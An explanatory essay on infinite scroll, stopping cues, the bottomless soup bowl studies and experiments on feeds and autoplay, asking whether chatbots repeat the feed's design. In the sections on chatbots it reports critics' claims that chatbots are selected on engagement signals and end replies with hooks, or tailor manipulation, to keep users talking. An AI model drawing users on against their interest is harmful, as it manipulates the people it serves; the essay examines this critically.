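# Infinite scroll and chatbots that do not end the conversation: what the design evidence shows and whether it carries over

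## Infinite scroll and the claim that chatbots repeat it

Infinite scroll is a page design that loads more items automatically as the user nears the bottom, so the user never reaches it. Most social media apps use this design for their feeds, the lists of posts, pictures or videos that users see when they open the app. By 2025, several critics, including some who had helped build social media, were arguing that chatbots repeat the design in another form, because companies tune them to keep people talking and the conversation has no natural end. One difficulty with this comparison is that a feed continues unless the user stops it, while a chatbot stops after each reply until the user writes again.

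### How a feed worked before and after

Before infinite scroll, websites relied on pagination, which splits content into pages that the user must request one at a time. PhobosLab's *“Load More” is not the Answer* (2010) treats pagination as a solved problem. Its examples are Google's search results, forum software that split long threads after a set number of posts, and the author's own blog, which showed at most eight entries. At the end of a page, the reader clicked a number or a "next" link, which sent a request to the server, the computer that holds the site. The server sent back a whole new page, and the browser replaced the old page with it, starting from the top.

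*A Media History of the Infinite Feed* (Guarna, 2026) describes this older web as one where users and servers took turns. A reader had to press the refresh button even to find out whether a page had changed. HTTP, the set of rules browsers use to request pages, suited this turn-taking because it is "stateless", meaning that the server handles each request without keeping a record of earlier ones. This let a server handle far more people at once than a chatroom system, which had to hold a connection open for each user.

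Removing the wait required a way to fetch new material without replacing the page. Microsoft developed one, XMLHttpRequest, in 2000 and used it in the web version of its Outlook mail program. In the Institute of Network Cultures' *The User Condition 02*, the designer Silvio Lorusso traces the technique through the web mail services Oddpost and Gmail to 2005, when Jesse James Garrett named the whole family of methods Ajax. In an infinite feed, a small program inside the page tracks how far the user has scrolled. When little is left, it requests the next batch from the server and adds it to the bottom of the list, ideally before the user gets there. The user no longer has to request the next page because the software does it.

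### Where the design came from

Two groups arrived at infinite scroll within about a year of each other. *Ideas and Invention (and the story of Bing's Image Search)* (Williams, 2012) dates one version to 2005, when Williams, Nick Craswell and Julie Farago were working on image search at Microsoft. Their search records showed that users stayed on the first page of results for around 75% of web queries but only 43% of image queries. For image search, covering 75% of queries took the first eight pages. One person had gone past page twenty, at roughly twenty images a page, before clicking on a picture. Removing the clicks between pages seemed an obvious way to help users, so the team let them scroll through up to 1,000 images instead. When a reader later asked how the team knew that people had been suffering through the clicks, Williams guessed that the evidence came from user studies and timing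 measurements, and added that there was "probably some gut feel".

Journalists usually credit infinite scroll to Aza Raskin, who came up with the idea in 2006 at the software firm Humanized. The firm called it Humanized History and built it into a news reader. In a comment on a web-design blog post, *No more “more” pages?* (Matt, 2006), Raskin explained that his team had learned of Microsoft's version only after making their own, and that they thought Microsoft's was a poor implementation of a good concept.

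Humanized also argued from convenience, saying that clicking "next" interrupts people's reading and makes them think about how to get more content. The firm advised other designers, "Don't force the user to ask for more content: just give it to them." Raskin still describes the reasoning in much the same way. In Masters of Scale's *I regret it*, he recalls believing that a designer has failed if users have to make a decision they don't care about, and he presented infinite scroll to Twitter and Google as a more efficient interface. Phones helped the idea spread, because people have to scroll on a narrow screen anyway. Smashing Magazine's *Infinite Scroll* (2013) recommended it as an efficient way to browse the mass of material on social media, but warned that a page without an end disorients some people.

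In the early years, the main complaint about infinite scroll was that it disoriented readers. The scrollbar jumped about, and readers could not find an item again. Coding Horror's *The End of Pagination* pointed out that the links at the foot of the page moved out of reach whenever readers scrolled near them.

Humanized also wrote that because the page break interrupts people, "it gives them the opportunity to leave the site", and many of them do. (Matt credits these words to Raskin's colleague Atul Varma.) So the firm's original pitch already presented people leaving at the end of a page as a fault to repair. Microsoft noticed something similar on its Live.com search site, where people looked at more results once the "next page" link was gone. Two readers who commented on Matt's post were unconvinced. One thought the pause at the bottom of a results page could be good because it makes people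 consider what they are really searching for. The other doubted that looking at more search results was the goal at all. In 2008 the developer Paul Irish released a plugin that let ordinary WordPress sites add infinite scroll, and he listed among its advantages that it kept users on the site "far better".

### Raskin's change of mind

By 2019 Raskin was saying in public that the easiest design to use is not always the best one for the user or for humanity. He co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against the harms of social media. In NPR's *How will two landmark social media verdicts reshape how we use this technology?* (2026), an interview after he testified in a lawsuit against Meta, he compared infinite scroll to a wine glass that refills itself while the drinker is not looking, so that the drinker never sees the bottom and drinks more. On this account,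 infinite scroll removes a stopping cue, which is a feature of an activity that marks a point to stop or decide whether to go on.

Raskin says that knowing exactly how infinite scroll worked did not protect him from it. He would slip away from dinners to scroll in the bathroom, and he broke the habit by writing software that added a little friction, meaning effort or delay before the next step. He would like platforms to do the same. In NPR's *Why infinite scroll’s inventor wants to kill his creation*, he also suggests going back to requiring a click to load the next page.

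He blames the business around the design, in which "incentives eat intentions". Hwb's *A family guide to understanding infinite scroll*, written for parents in Wales, explains that the longer people browse, the more adverts a service can show them and the more data it can collect. Guarna traces this incentive to the mid-1990s, when internet entrepreneurs discovered they could make more money from what people did online than from selling them a connection, and began to want every step to be frictionless.

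Raskin's account is good evidence of what infinite scroll was for and how it works, but weaker evidence of how large its effect is. His own habit is a single case. He has estimated that scrolling wastes half a million human lifetimes every month, but he gives the number from memory, warns that he does not recall it exactly, and does not explain how it was calculated.

### What a chatbot does

A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a language model behind a message box. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue the text it receives, a fragment at a time. Further training makes it continue a question with something like a helpful answer. When the user sends a message, the software passes it to the model along with the earlier conversation. The model generates a reply and marks where it ends, and the system then waits for the user's next message. Each message from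 either party is a turn, and a user's turn and the chatbot's reply form an exchange.

The basic mechanics of a chatbot conversation are closer to those of the paginated web than to those of the feed that replaced it. Each reply answers a user's request and then ends, so the user has to act at every exchange, and designers can add constraints there. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Gero, 2026), 24 people used six versions of a writing chatbot, each of which slowed, limited or redirected what they could ask for or do with the reply. All six made the task longer and more laborious than an ordinary chatbot did, and left people feeling that the text was more their own.

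Users do not see how the company picked the chatbot they are talking to. Developers compare many candidate versions, partly on tests of ability and partly on user behaviour. A company can give one version to some users and another to the rest, then check which group sends more messages, gives more approving ratings or comes back more often the following week. These measures are called engagement signals. They are hard to interpret because people return both to tools that serve them well and to tools they find difficult to stop using, and a count of returning users does not distinguish the two.

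### The argument

Raskin told NPR that the race for attention has become a race for intimacy, in which companies want their AI to hold the closest place in a person's life. Daniel Barcay, the host of the Center for Humane Technology's *Echo Chambers of One*, described how infinite scroll removes stopping cues, then argued that chatbots affect people more deeply under the same incentive to keep them engaged. Instagram co-founder Kevin Systrom complained in 2025 that every answer he got from a chatbot ended in "another little question" meant to draw another question from him. Slashdot relayed the remark in *AI Chatbots Are 'Juicing Engagement' Instead of Being Useful, Instagram Co-founder Warns*. Washington Post reporter Nitasha Tiku argued for the claim in the title of a podcast from The Nation, *Chatbots Are Repeating Social Media’s Harms* (2025). Among researchers, *The AI Genie Phenomenon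 and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) describes chatbots as sociable and without stopping cues, so that each validating reply encourages another message. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for mental health support, contrasts chatbots with human conversations, which have natural stopping points.

In *Chatbot the ultimate social media feed*, Idiomdrottning records a short online argument in which one person calls the chatbot "literally an infinite feed" and another replies that it is not feeding anyone content. *AI Watchdog* (2026) accepts that chatbots can manipulate people but distinguishes this from manipulative screen design, because a chatbot can generate the manipulation on the spot from the conversation so far and tailor it to one user.

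None of the critics sets the reasoning out in full. Put together from its pieces, it goes like this:

1. Removing a feed's endpoint makes people use it for longer than they want.
2. A chatbot conversation lacks an endpoint in the same sense.
3. Companies select chatbots on signals that reward continuing.
4. Chatbots selected in this way produce messages that keep users from leaving.
5. The added use is unwanted or harmful.

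Therefore, remedies designed for feeds suit chatbots.

To show that feeds cause unwanted use, a study has to measure more than minutes, because unwanted use is use beyond what the user would have chosen on reflection. Microsoft's searchers looked at more results once the "next page" link was removed, but they may have been glad to. Barcay gives an everyday example of the difference between what people want and what they want to want. He wants to want to fall asleep over a serious textbook, but he seems to want YouTube.

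The comparison also depends heavily on what "endpoint" means. If it means the point where the material runs out, a chatbot has none, because another message will always bring another reply. If it means a point where the supply stops until the user does something, a chatbot has one after every reply, while an infinite feed has none. Pagination stopped users often even though the material rarely ran out, and someone searching for chocolate cake could still find more results past page twenty.

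The claims about how companies select chatbots and what the selected chatbots write could be true whichever meaning is used. Even when a conversation pauses after each reply, the last line of the reply may keep it going by giving the user a reason to answer, which is what Systrom was complaining about.

Raskin's proposals for feeds, a short delay or a click for the next page, would restore the pause that infinite scroll removed. A chatbot already pauses after each reply, so these remedies may not help even if chatbots hold people longer than they would like. A remedy for chatbots might have to change the wording of replies, the signals that companies select for, or the length of the whole session.

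## What a stopping cue is and how it is thought to work

Whether a chatbot's pause after each reply can work like the old page break depends on what a stopping cue is and why it makes people stop.

The psychologist Adam Alter popularized the idea in his book *Irresistible* and a 2017 TED talk, *Why our screens make us less happy*, which has more than 3.7 million views. A press summary of the talk, excerpted in NYU Stern's *Professor Adam Alter's TED talk on the impact of mobile devices*, describes stopping cues as signals to move on, such as reaching the end of a newspaper. Consumer Researcher's *Kids and the Screen-Time Black Hole* adds the last page of a magazine article and the credits of a weekly television show, after which viewers had to do something else until the next episode. Alter believes that people run on autopilot until something in their heads or surroundings prompts them to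 move on. In NYU Stern's *Insights from Professor Adam Alter's book, "Irresistible," are cited*, he gives the end of a feed as an example and says that removing the endpoint disables the cue.

Alter also writes of a "stopping rule", by which he means two things. SuperSummary's *Index of Terms* quotes a passage from *Irresistible* in which it is a cue that led customers to stop shopping, which is a feature of the shop. In his advice to television viewers, which Lifehacker Australia passed on, it is a hard ending that viewers set for themselves. It is clearer to use "cue" for a feature of the activity and "rule" for a limit that people set for themselves.

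By that definition, a stopping cue must belong to the activity and mark a particular point in it. Fullness, boredom and a sore thumb may make someone stop, but they don't count because they belong to the person. A clock in the corner of the screen doesn't count either, because it marks no particular point in the activity. The definition includes points where no more content is available, such as the credits of a weekly show, and points where there is more, such as the bottom of a page of search results. It doesn't specify what happens if the person does nothing. Nothing more loads at the bottom of a page, but the next episode on a streaming service may start automatically.

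### The bottomless soup bowl

The usual illustration of a missing cue is a bowl of soup that never empties. Tristan Harris, a former Google employee who later co-founded the Center for Humane Technology with Raskin, used it in a 2016 essay. According to B&T's *Ex-Googler Attacks Tech World For Hijacking People's Minds*, Harris argued that news feeds exploit the same principle because they refill automatically and "purposely eliminate any reason for you to pause, reconsider or leave". Raskin's self-refilling wine glass illustrates the same idea.

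The bowl comes from an experiment by the food researcher Brian Wansink. In *Bottomless Bowls*, Wansink, Painter and North (2005) served 54 people, most of them young men, tomato soup for lunch at a table for four. Two of the four bowls were ordinary. The other two slowly refilled as the diner ate, through a hidden tube that ran from a hole in the bottom of the bowl, under the table, to a pot of soup. The researchers told everyone to eat as much as they wanted and not to move the bowl, and encouraged them to believe the study was about the bowls' colours. After 20 minutes, the researchers weighed the remaining soup to work out how much each person had eaten.

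People with ordinary bowls ate 8.5 ounces on average, and people with self-refilling bowls ate 14.7 ounces, or 73% more. The second group ate 113 more calories without noticing. They guessed on average that they had eaten 127 calories but had eaten 268, while people with ordinary bowls guessed 123 and had eaten 155. The two groups reported being about equally full.

Harris's comparison with feeds leaves out how the bowls worked. The level in a self-refilling bowl did go down, but much more slowly than in an ordinary one. A server topped up the ordinary bowls whenever they were down to a quarter, so those diners could keep eating too. The experiment therefore tested the effect of a misleading visual cue about how much people had eaten, not the effect of removing the end of a meal. Wansink and his colleagues did not ask whether anyone regretted the extra soup, so the result shows that diners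 ate more without noticing, but not whether they ate more than they wanted.

### Can the result be trusted?

In September 2018, Cornell University found that Wansink, who then worked there, had committed academic misconduct, including misreporting data and using problematic statistics. He admitted errors and poor record-keeping but denied fraud, and predicted that other groups would support, extend or modify all his findings (Retraction Watch, *Wansink admits mistakes, but says there was "no fraud, no intentional misreporting"*, 2018). The medical journal JAMA and its sister journals had just retracted six of his papers because his team could not produce the original survey sheets. One of the six was a study of how serving bowl size affects eating (The Washington Times, 2018).

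As of March 2026, PubMed listed neither a retraction nor an expression of concern for the soup paper, *Bottomless bowls*. This is only mildly reassuring, because there may have been no official check of the paper. Cornell had promised to examine what Wansink had published since 2005 and to release a summary. But *A coda to the Wansink story* (2023) prints a letter in which the provost says the review covered only papers linked to federal funding and that Cornell would not release it. Wansink and his co-authors reported funding the soup study with internal University of Illinois money, so the review probably left it out.

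The paper itself also has oddities. With two bowls of each kind at every table, the groups should have been about equal, yet 23 people had ordinary bowls and 31 had self-refilling ones. In January 2004, a month after the journal received the manuscript, the East Tennessean's *Bad eating habits bigger portions cause of obesity* (2004) reported that students with bottomless bowls ate 40% more, not 73%. In *Did that bottomless soup bowl experiment ever happen* (2019), the statistician Andrew Gelman could not decide whether Wansink had run the experiment at all. His reasons for doubt were the errors that the data analyst James Heathers had found in the paper's numbers and the difficulty of building such a bowl. But he also noted that two co-authors had signed the paper and that Wansink had described the apparatus at length, including a practice run in which chicken noodle soup clogged the tubes.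 The averages, spreads and group sizes in the paper do yield the test statistic it reports, so its main comparison is at least arithmetically sound.

The bowl itself can be built. For *Episodic Memory and Appetite Regulation in Humans* (2012), Jeffrey Brunstrom and colleagues at the University of Bristol made one with a pump that could fill or drain it. Only six volunteers showed any awareness of the pumping, and the team replaced them to reach 100 who showed none.

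A much larger study has since confirmed the main finding. In *Visual cues and food intake*, Lopez, Choi and colleagues (2024) rebuilt Wansink's table and preregistered their hypothesis and analysis before collecting data. They analysed 464 people, more than eight times as many as Wansink had. Those with self-refilling bowls ate 32% more, according to the study's entry in FORRT's *Bottomless Bowls*, a database of replications. The difference was 0.45 standard deviations, compared with about 0.82 in Wansink's figures, so the effect is real but roughly half as large as the one Harris made famous. As in Wansink's study, the people with self-refilling bowls did not report feeling significantly fuller.

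The replication also bears on the objection that the soup eaters were deceived, whereas everyone knows that a feed refills. Lopez and colleagues left out 168 people who had seen the tube, noticed the refilling or heard of Wansink's study, along with others at their tables. When the team analysed these people separately, those with self-refilling bowls again ate more, by 0.54 standard deviations. This hints, but only weakly, that the effect can persist when people know about the trick, because the group mixed people who had noticed with tablemates who may not have.

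### Three accounts of why a cue works

Wansink and his co-authors suggested that parents divide large bags of snacks into small ones. If a child then eats less, it may be because the end of each bag makes the child decide whether to have another. Fetching and opening the next bag may also be a nuisance, or one bag may look like a proper serving and so feel like enough. The same explanations could apply to the end of a web page, and they lead to different predictions about what happens when a designer removes that endpoint.

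| Account | What happens when the cue goes | Whose behaviour changes most | What could replace the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cue prompts a decision | People pass points where they would have chosen to stop | People who want to limit themselves | Anything that makes them notice the choice, even if continuing costs nothing |
| The cue adds effort | People take further items that were not worth a click | People who were nearly indifferent about continuing, whether or not they want to cut down | A delay or an extra step |
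| The cue signals a normal amount | People lose track and drift past their usual amount | People who judge by what they can see | A running count, or a unit that looks complete |

The main evidence for the decision account comes from research on partitions. In *The Effect of Partitions on Controlling Consumption* (2008), Amar Cheema and Dilip Soman divided chocolates and gambling money into smaller packets. People consumed less than when they had the same quantity in one lot. They also took longer to decide and remembered more accurately how much they had consumed, as one would expect if the boundaries drew their attention.

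Opening a packet also takes a little effort, and Cheema and Soman described partitions as working because this effort draws attention to the decision. But their results suggest that effort is not the whole explanation. Partitions had less effect on people who were not trying to control their consumption, even though opening a packet takes them just as much effort. The effect also weakened as people got used to the partitions, but less so when the partitions kept changing.

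Filipek (2025), in *Captive Platforms*, applies the decision account to feeds. He borrows Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, reflective thinking, and argues that a page break gives users a chance to reflect, while without such breaks they keep responding to whatever appears next. His paper is theoretical and contains no experiment that separates the effect of losing a decision from the effect of losing a click.

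The soup experiment gives almost no support to the effort account, since a spoonful takes the same effort from either bowl. It fits the normal-amount account, which Wansink and his co-authors favoured. They argued that the food in a bowl suggests an appropriate amount to eat, and that diners watch the level so they don't have to monitor their own fullness. When they served 18-ounce bowls of soup in a cafeteria before the main experiment, most people stopped at a point they could see, with 61% finishing the bowl and another 28% stopping within about an ounce of halfway.

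Other laboratories have found related effects. *Keeping Pace with Your Eating* reports an experiment with a bowl that could secretly refill or drain. People ate more slowly when the soup seemed to be disappearing too fast than when it seemed to be lasting. This shows that people use the visible level to set their pace, but not that they use it to decide when to stop. Robinson, Henderson and colleagues found that just seeing a smaller portion of a snack changed what people regarded as normal, and that they later ate less of it.

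The end of a page of search results could have worked in all of these ways, because it interrupted the reader, required a click and a wait, and completed a unit. Infinite scroll removed all three at once, so when Microsoft's searchers looked at more results without the "next page" link, the increase could not show which loss was responsible. The feed experiments in the next section have the same problem.

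The accounts have different implications for chatbots. On the effort account, chatbot users should be less prone to drift than users of the old paginated web, because writing a message takes more effort than clicking "next". On the decision account, the pause after a reply helps only if users treat it as a moment to choose. Cheema and Soman's finding that people get used to partitions suggests that users may stop noticing a pause that takes the same form after every reply. The normal-amount account offers little guidance, because few people have any idea how many exchanges make a normal conversation.

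### What a stopping cue is not

Critics of feeds often mention missing stopping cues and unpredictable rewards together, but a designer can change one without changing the other. A stopping cue gives people an occasion to consider stopping, while rewards give them a reason to go on. Psychologists call a reward schedule "variable-ratio" when the reward comes after an unpredictable number of actions, as it does on a slot machine, and behaviour trained this way is slow to fade once the rewards stop. Filipek argues that feeds work similarly, because users cannot tell which swipe will bring up something good. A paginated list can offer equally unpredictable rewards, even though each page ends with a stopping cue. By Filipek's account, feeds mostly showed posts in order of time during the first years of infinite scroll, and began ranking them by predicted engagement only around 2012.

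Much of habit's effect comes before a stopping cue can matter, when someone waiting in a queue opens an app without having decided to. With autoplay, the next video starts if the user does nothing. Harris objected that video services start it after a countdown "instead of waiting for you to make a conscious choice". The countdown is itself a cue, since it marks the end of one item and the start of another, but the person who wants to stop has to make the effort.

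Friction and stopping cues overlap, but they are different things. A "load more" button is both, because it marks a boundary and requires a click. A slow connection adds friction but isn't a cue, because it marks no boundary. A line across a feed marking the end of the new posts is a cue, but it adds no friction if users can scroll straight past it. Remedies that only slow people down therefore depend on the effort account, while reminders that users can dismiss at once depend on one of the other accounts.

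"Dark pattern" is a much wider term. It came into use around 2010 for interfaces that trick people into doing things they did not mean to do, such as a subscription with a hidden cancel button. Infinite scroll need not trick anyone, since users can see what it does. It fits better among the attention-capture designs that Alberto Monge Roffarello, Kai Lukoff and Luigi De Russis describe in *Defining and Identifying Attention Capture Deceptive Designs in Digital Interfaces* (2023). These designs exploit psychological weaknesses to hold people's attention, and often leave them feeling that they have lost control or wasted their time. The class includes infinite scroll and autoplay, but also notifications that call people back to an app, which have nothing to do with stopping cues.

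The term "addictive design" increasingly appears in policy documents. One example is *Addictive online design* (2026), a report for policymakers by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *ADDICT*, a study published by Vienna's Chamber of Labour, Wiesböck, Wang and colleagues (2026) drew on 270 sources to classify the social media features that carry a risk of addiction. They count generative AI among the kinds of platform that use addictive design, but add that the form of this design depends on a platform's purpose and that some techniques occur only on certain kinds of platform. Putting chatbots and feeds in the same broad class therefore does not show that chatbots lack stopping cues.

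### Four cases

The end of a book chapter is a simple example of a stopping cue. It marks a place to stop, and it works with hardly any friction, since the reader only has to turn a page to go on. Novelists can undermine the cue with a cliffhanger, which leaves the chapter break in place but gives the reader a strong reason to ignore it.

An autoplaying series still has stopping cues if the viewer can see one episode end and the next begin. If the service cuts the credits short and starts the next episode within seconds, the boundary remains, but viewers have almost no time to think about stopping. It seems better to call this a weakened cue than a missing one, especially as viewers may still take the end of an episode as a sign that they have watched a normal amount.

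Slot machines are a harder case to explain. Every spin ends and the player has to act to start another, yet slot machines are the standard example of an activity that people struggle to leave. Lifehacker Australia describes the player's state as a "ludic loop", a near-trance that comes from doing the same thing over and over. A halt therefore works as a stopping cue only if it stands out from the activity's repeated pattern as a place where one might stop, and the end of a spin is part of that pattern. This weakens the argument that a chatbot must be safer than a feed simply because it waits for the user.

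Most telephone calls end without much trouble because the callers produce the stopping cue themselves, with a remark such as "okay, well" that gives the other person a chance to finish. The call has no built-in cue such as the end of a page, the credits or the last spoonful, and the callers are unlikely to run out of things to say. Such a remark fits the definition if a feature of the activity can be something a participant says. Whether a conversation has a stopping cue then depends partly on how each party talks, and either party can withhold it.

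## What experiments on endless feeds have found

The first premise of the argument is that removing a feed's endpoint makes people use it for longer than they want. A good test would randomly assign people to either an endless feed or the same posts divided into pages, compare how long the two groups stayed, and ask both how long they had wanted to stay. Companies that run feeds could do this fairly easily because they already test different versions on different users. Outside researchers mostly have to watch people scroll or change the feed with their own software.

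### How people scroll and why they stop

In 2023 Jan Ole Rixen and colleagues studied when people scroll through social media on their phones and what makes them stop. *Scrolling in the Deep* (Meinhardt, Rietzler and colleagues, 2025) draws on several of their results. In sessions of more than ten minutes, people mostly scrolled. They reported better moods in sessions that included something besides scrolling, and they often regretted scrolling when they had done it to put off a task or cope with bad feelings.

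Sessions also tended to be shorter when people said they had stopped because of work rather than leisure. *Can't Stop* (Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues, 2026) adds that Rixen's participants scrolled 18% less during work-related activities than during leisure. So some sessions end partly for reasons outside the feed, as one would expect if the feed itself offers no occasion to stop. But work also interrupts people reading a newspaper, and these results include no comparison with people who had the same feed divided into pages. The finding about mood is also hard to interpret, because scrolling may lower people's mood, or people in a low mood may be more likely to do nothing but scroll.

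Meinhardt and his co-authors chose to suggest a break after 15 minutes of scrolling, partly because an earlier study had found that most people felt negative about their phone use after roughly 10 to 20 minutes. People who scroll past that point are continuing after much of the enjoyment has gone, which is close to the premise. But they might have continued through a paginated feed as well.

For *"I Don't Even Remember What I Read"* (2022), Amanda Baughan and colleagues gave 43 people in the United States an app called Chirp, through which they read Twitter and answered occasional questions about their experience. The researchers were studying "normative dissociation", the everyday state of being so absorbed in something that one loses track of oneself, as in a novel or a daydream. Some participants welcomed it as a break. Others slipped into it without meaning to, took in little of what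 they read and felt that they had wasted their time. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, Baughan's team thought that people in this state may find it hard to leave because they lose access to their own will.

Baughan's team also changed the app so that users could sort accounts into lists, read one list at a time, and see labels marking what they had already read. These changes reduced dissociation, as did notices about time limits and statistics on use. A short list soon runs out of new posts, and a label can mark where the new posts end, so both can act as stopping cues without making it harder to scroll. This fits better with the idea that cues work by prompting a decision than with the idea that they work by adding effort. But the result is about absorption, and people can be less absorbed without leaving any sooner.

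Users sometimes blame other features more than endless scrolling for making them feel less in control of their time. *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* (2021) reports a survey of 120 YouTube users, who said autoplay and recommendations had this effect most.

Some researchers treat it as settled that infinite scroll makes people spend more time on feeds. In *Can't Stop*, Meinhardt and colleagues write that it substantially extends screen time. *Scrolling in the Deep* makes the milder claim that it "can lead to prolonged screen time", citing a study by Thomas Mildner and Gian-Luca Savino. Meinhardt's team reports that 25% of participants in that study regretted how long they had spent scrolling through Facebook's feed. But people might also regret a long session on a feed divided into pages, so regret alone cannot show that infinite scroll made the session longer.

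### Turning off autoplay on Netflix

The most informative experiment on automatic continuation took place on Netflix rather than on a social media feed. When an episode nears its closing credits, Netflix shows a button for the next one. If autoplay is on, which is the default, the next episode starts after five seconds unless the viewer does something. If autoplay is off, it starts only when the viewer presses the button.

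For *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay*, Schaffner and colleagues (2024) recruited 76 people in the United States who watched Netflix at least three times a week. They randomly assigned 38 to turn autoplay off and 38 to keep it on for 10 to 17 days. A browser extension checked that participants did not change the setting. Afterwards, participants requested their personal data from Netflix and gave the researchers their viewing histories, which showed exact viewing times for the study and the six months before it.

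Before the study, participants averaged about 50 minutes of viewing a day, in sessions of about 56 minutes. The researchers counted two viewings as one session if less than ten minutes separated them. Turning autoplay off shortened the average session by 17.6 minutes, nearly a third, compared with the group that kept it on. The average gap between videos grew by about 24 seconds. A few pauses of that length add up to far less than 17 minutes, so people must have been leaving earlier rather than just taking longer over each episode.

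The researchers also report that daily viewing rose in both groups during the study, but by 21 minutes less in the group without autoplay. They attribute the general rise to the Hawthorne effect, the tendency of people to behave differently when they know they are being studied. Taking part probably made people think about Netflix more and visit it more often. The group without autoplay watched more each day than before even though its sessions were shorter, which suggests that its members started more sessions. Autoplay therefore seems to affect how long people keep watching, but this experiment gives no clear evidence that it affects how soon they come back.

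In the University of Chicago's *UChicago scientists study the hidden cost of Netflix’s autoplay*, the researchers say that five seconds is hardly enough for viewers to recall why they opened Netflix, and that the longer gap without autoplay lets them reflect. This is the decision account of stopping cues, and it would explain why one press of a button mattered so much. But the study recorded what people watched, not what they thought during the gap, so the effort account also fits. Some viewers may not have cared enough about the next episode to reach for the remote.

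Some of the lost minutes may also have been ones when nobody was watching. Several participants said they used Netflix to relax or fall asleep, others kept it on as background noise, and one played a series for their dog. Autoplay can start another episode after someone has fallen asleep, and the viewing history counts it. Turning autoplay off stops playback when the current episode ends. The researchers did not separate these minutes from the time people spent watching.

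The exact size of the effect is uncertain for statistical reasons as well. To judge whether the difference was due to chance, the researchers compared each group's average during the study with its averages over 164 earlier, heavily overlapping periods of the same length. This comparison shows how much the same people's viewing varied over time, but it is weaker evidence of how the result might have differed with another 76 people. With 38 people in each group, a few heavy viewers could shift an average by several minutes.

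The experiment gives only weak evidence that the extra viewing was unwanted. Before it began, 95% of participants agreed that they were in control of how long they spent on Netflix, and 84% agreed that they watched a reasonable amount. But 62% disagreed that they liked videos to play automatically, although all of them had autoplay on. Afterwards, without having seen the results, participants were split on whether autoplay's drawbacks outweighed its convenience. The researchers had excluded anyone who had ever turned autoplay off, so the people most bothered by it were probably missing.

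### Changing several features at once

Most studies of social media feeds have changed more than one design feature at once. Hank Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built a browser extension called Purpose Mode, which lets people switch off designs meant to capture their attention on X, Facebook, LinkedIn and YouTube. It can replace infinite scroll with a "show more" button, stop videos from playing automatically and remove the material at the sides of the page. According to the university's *Purpose Mode Helps Social Media Users Stay Focused*, 29 people reported feeling distracted 28% of the time on these sites before using the extension, and 7% of the time during the week they used it.

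In *Can't Stop*, Meinhardt and colleagues describe this as 21% less distraction, but the drop is 21 percentage points, which means participants felt distracted only a quarter as often as before. That is a large change, but all participants went through the two weeks in the same order and knew which week was supposed to help. The study had no second group that kept using the ordinary sites, so some of the improvement could have come from participants' expectations or from reporting their own distraction for a week. Lee's team also measured distraction rather than excess time. A person can get distracted within two minutes of opening Facebook to find an event, or spend a planned hour looking at photographs without feeling distracted.

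Other researchers removed the feed altogether. In *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020), an experiment on Facebook, 14 people who lost their newsfeed scrolled 73% less each day than before. The group was small, and a drop was almost inevitable because they had little left to scroll through. They also liked fewer posts, with the median falling from 16 to 7. A second group of 15 kept the newsfeed and received reminders of what they had come to Facebook to do. They scrolled 42% less, although their feed was still endless. An endless feed therefore doesn't by itself determine how much people scroll, though it may make stopping harder.

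*SwitchTube* (2026), a study first presented in 2023, tested two interfaces in a custom app for watching YouTube. Focus Mode opened with a search box, and Explore Mode opened with recommendations. One participant searched for Vivaldi's "The Four Seasons" in Focus Mode, then switched to Explore Mode hours later and watched two random videos about vending machines. In interviews, participants said that without comments and recommendations they could do what they had come for and close the app. Yet across the 46 participants, Focus Mode increased the sense of control without reducing time in the app.

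Removing a feature that people found controlling did not make them leave earlier. This weakens the simple claim that such features keep people on a feed longer. It also makes time spent a questionable measure of a feed's harm.

### Pages against endless scrolling in search and shopping

Search and shopping sites allow a more direct comparison, because a designer can replace pages with endless scrolling without changing the results or their order. The online marketplace Etsy tried this in its search results around 2012. Dan McKinley, then an engineer there, described the outcome in his talk *Design for Continuous Experimentation*. Visitors with endless results clicked on fewer items and bought fewer through search, although their purchases overall did not fall. Etsy had expected people to buy more if they saw more items faster, and it went back to pages after the test.

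Google also introduced continuous scrolling in its search results, on phones in 2021 and on desktop computers in 2022, then began to restore pages in 2024. The company told the trade publication Search Engine Land that loading results people had not asked for had not made them significantly more satisfied, and that returning to pages would let it deliver results faster.

These cases seem to conflict with Microsoft's earlier experience on Live.com, where people looked at more results once the "next page" link was gone, because the companies were judging different things. A person can look at more search results without being happier with them, and may look at more because none is any good. Most searchers also leave when they find what they need. People who open a feed to pass the time have no such stopping point, so removing the page break may affect them more. If so, the effect of an endpoint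 depends on why someone is using the product. This matters for chatbots because people use them both for tasks and for company.

Of the studies described so far, Etsy's test comes closest to isolating the effect of removing the endpoint, and it found that people used search less. But the test was of shopping more than a decade ago, and it did not measure how long people would have wanted to browse.

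### Separating the endpoint from the rest of the feed

A modern feed combines endless loading with personalised ranking, autoplay and notifications, each of which could lengthen use. Ranking makes the next item more appealing, autoplay starts it without the user deciding to, and notifications bring people back. If a company introduces all of them and use goes up, the increase could come from any one of them, or from a combination that works only when all the parts are present. For example, endless loading might increase use much more when the next item is nearly always good than when the feed is dull.

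One experiment shows that recommendations can change behaviour while the interface stays the same. For *WatchLens* (2026), researchers built a video site and had each participant use two versions of it. The versions had the same home page, videos, layout and endpoint, and differed only in how the site chose which videos to suggest beside the one playing. When it suggested similar videos, people watched more of them in a session and spent longer watching.

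The table lists what changed in each experiment and helps to show what its result can be credited to.

| Experiment | Endless loading | Autoplay | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etsy's search test | Changed | Not involved | Unchanged |
| Schaffner and colleagues | Not involved | Switched off | Unchanged |
| *WatchLens* | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changed |
| Purpose Mode, from Carnegie Mellon University | Users could switch it off | Users could switch it off | Users could hide those at the side of the page |
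| *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'*, group without a newsfeed | Removed with the feed | Removed with the feed | Removed with the feed |

None of the experiments on social media changed only endless loading. Sauvik Das, who worked on Purpose Mode, says the data that regulators would need is "very siloed and difficult to measure".

Tech Policy Press' *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA* argues that addictive design involves a whole service, with the interface, the user's data and the algorithms working together to keep people there. On this view, it is a mistake to look for the effect of a single feature. The European Commission took a similar approach in its preliminary finding against TikTok in February 2026, which named infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations together, according to the European Parliamentary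 Research Service (2026).

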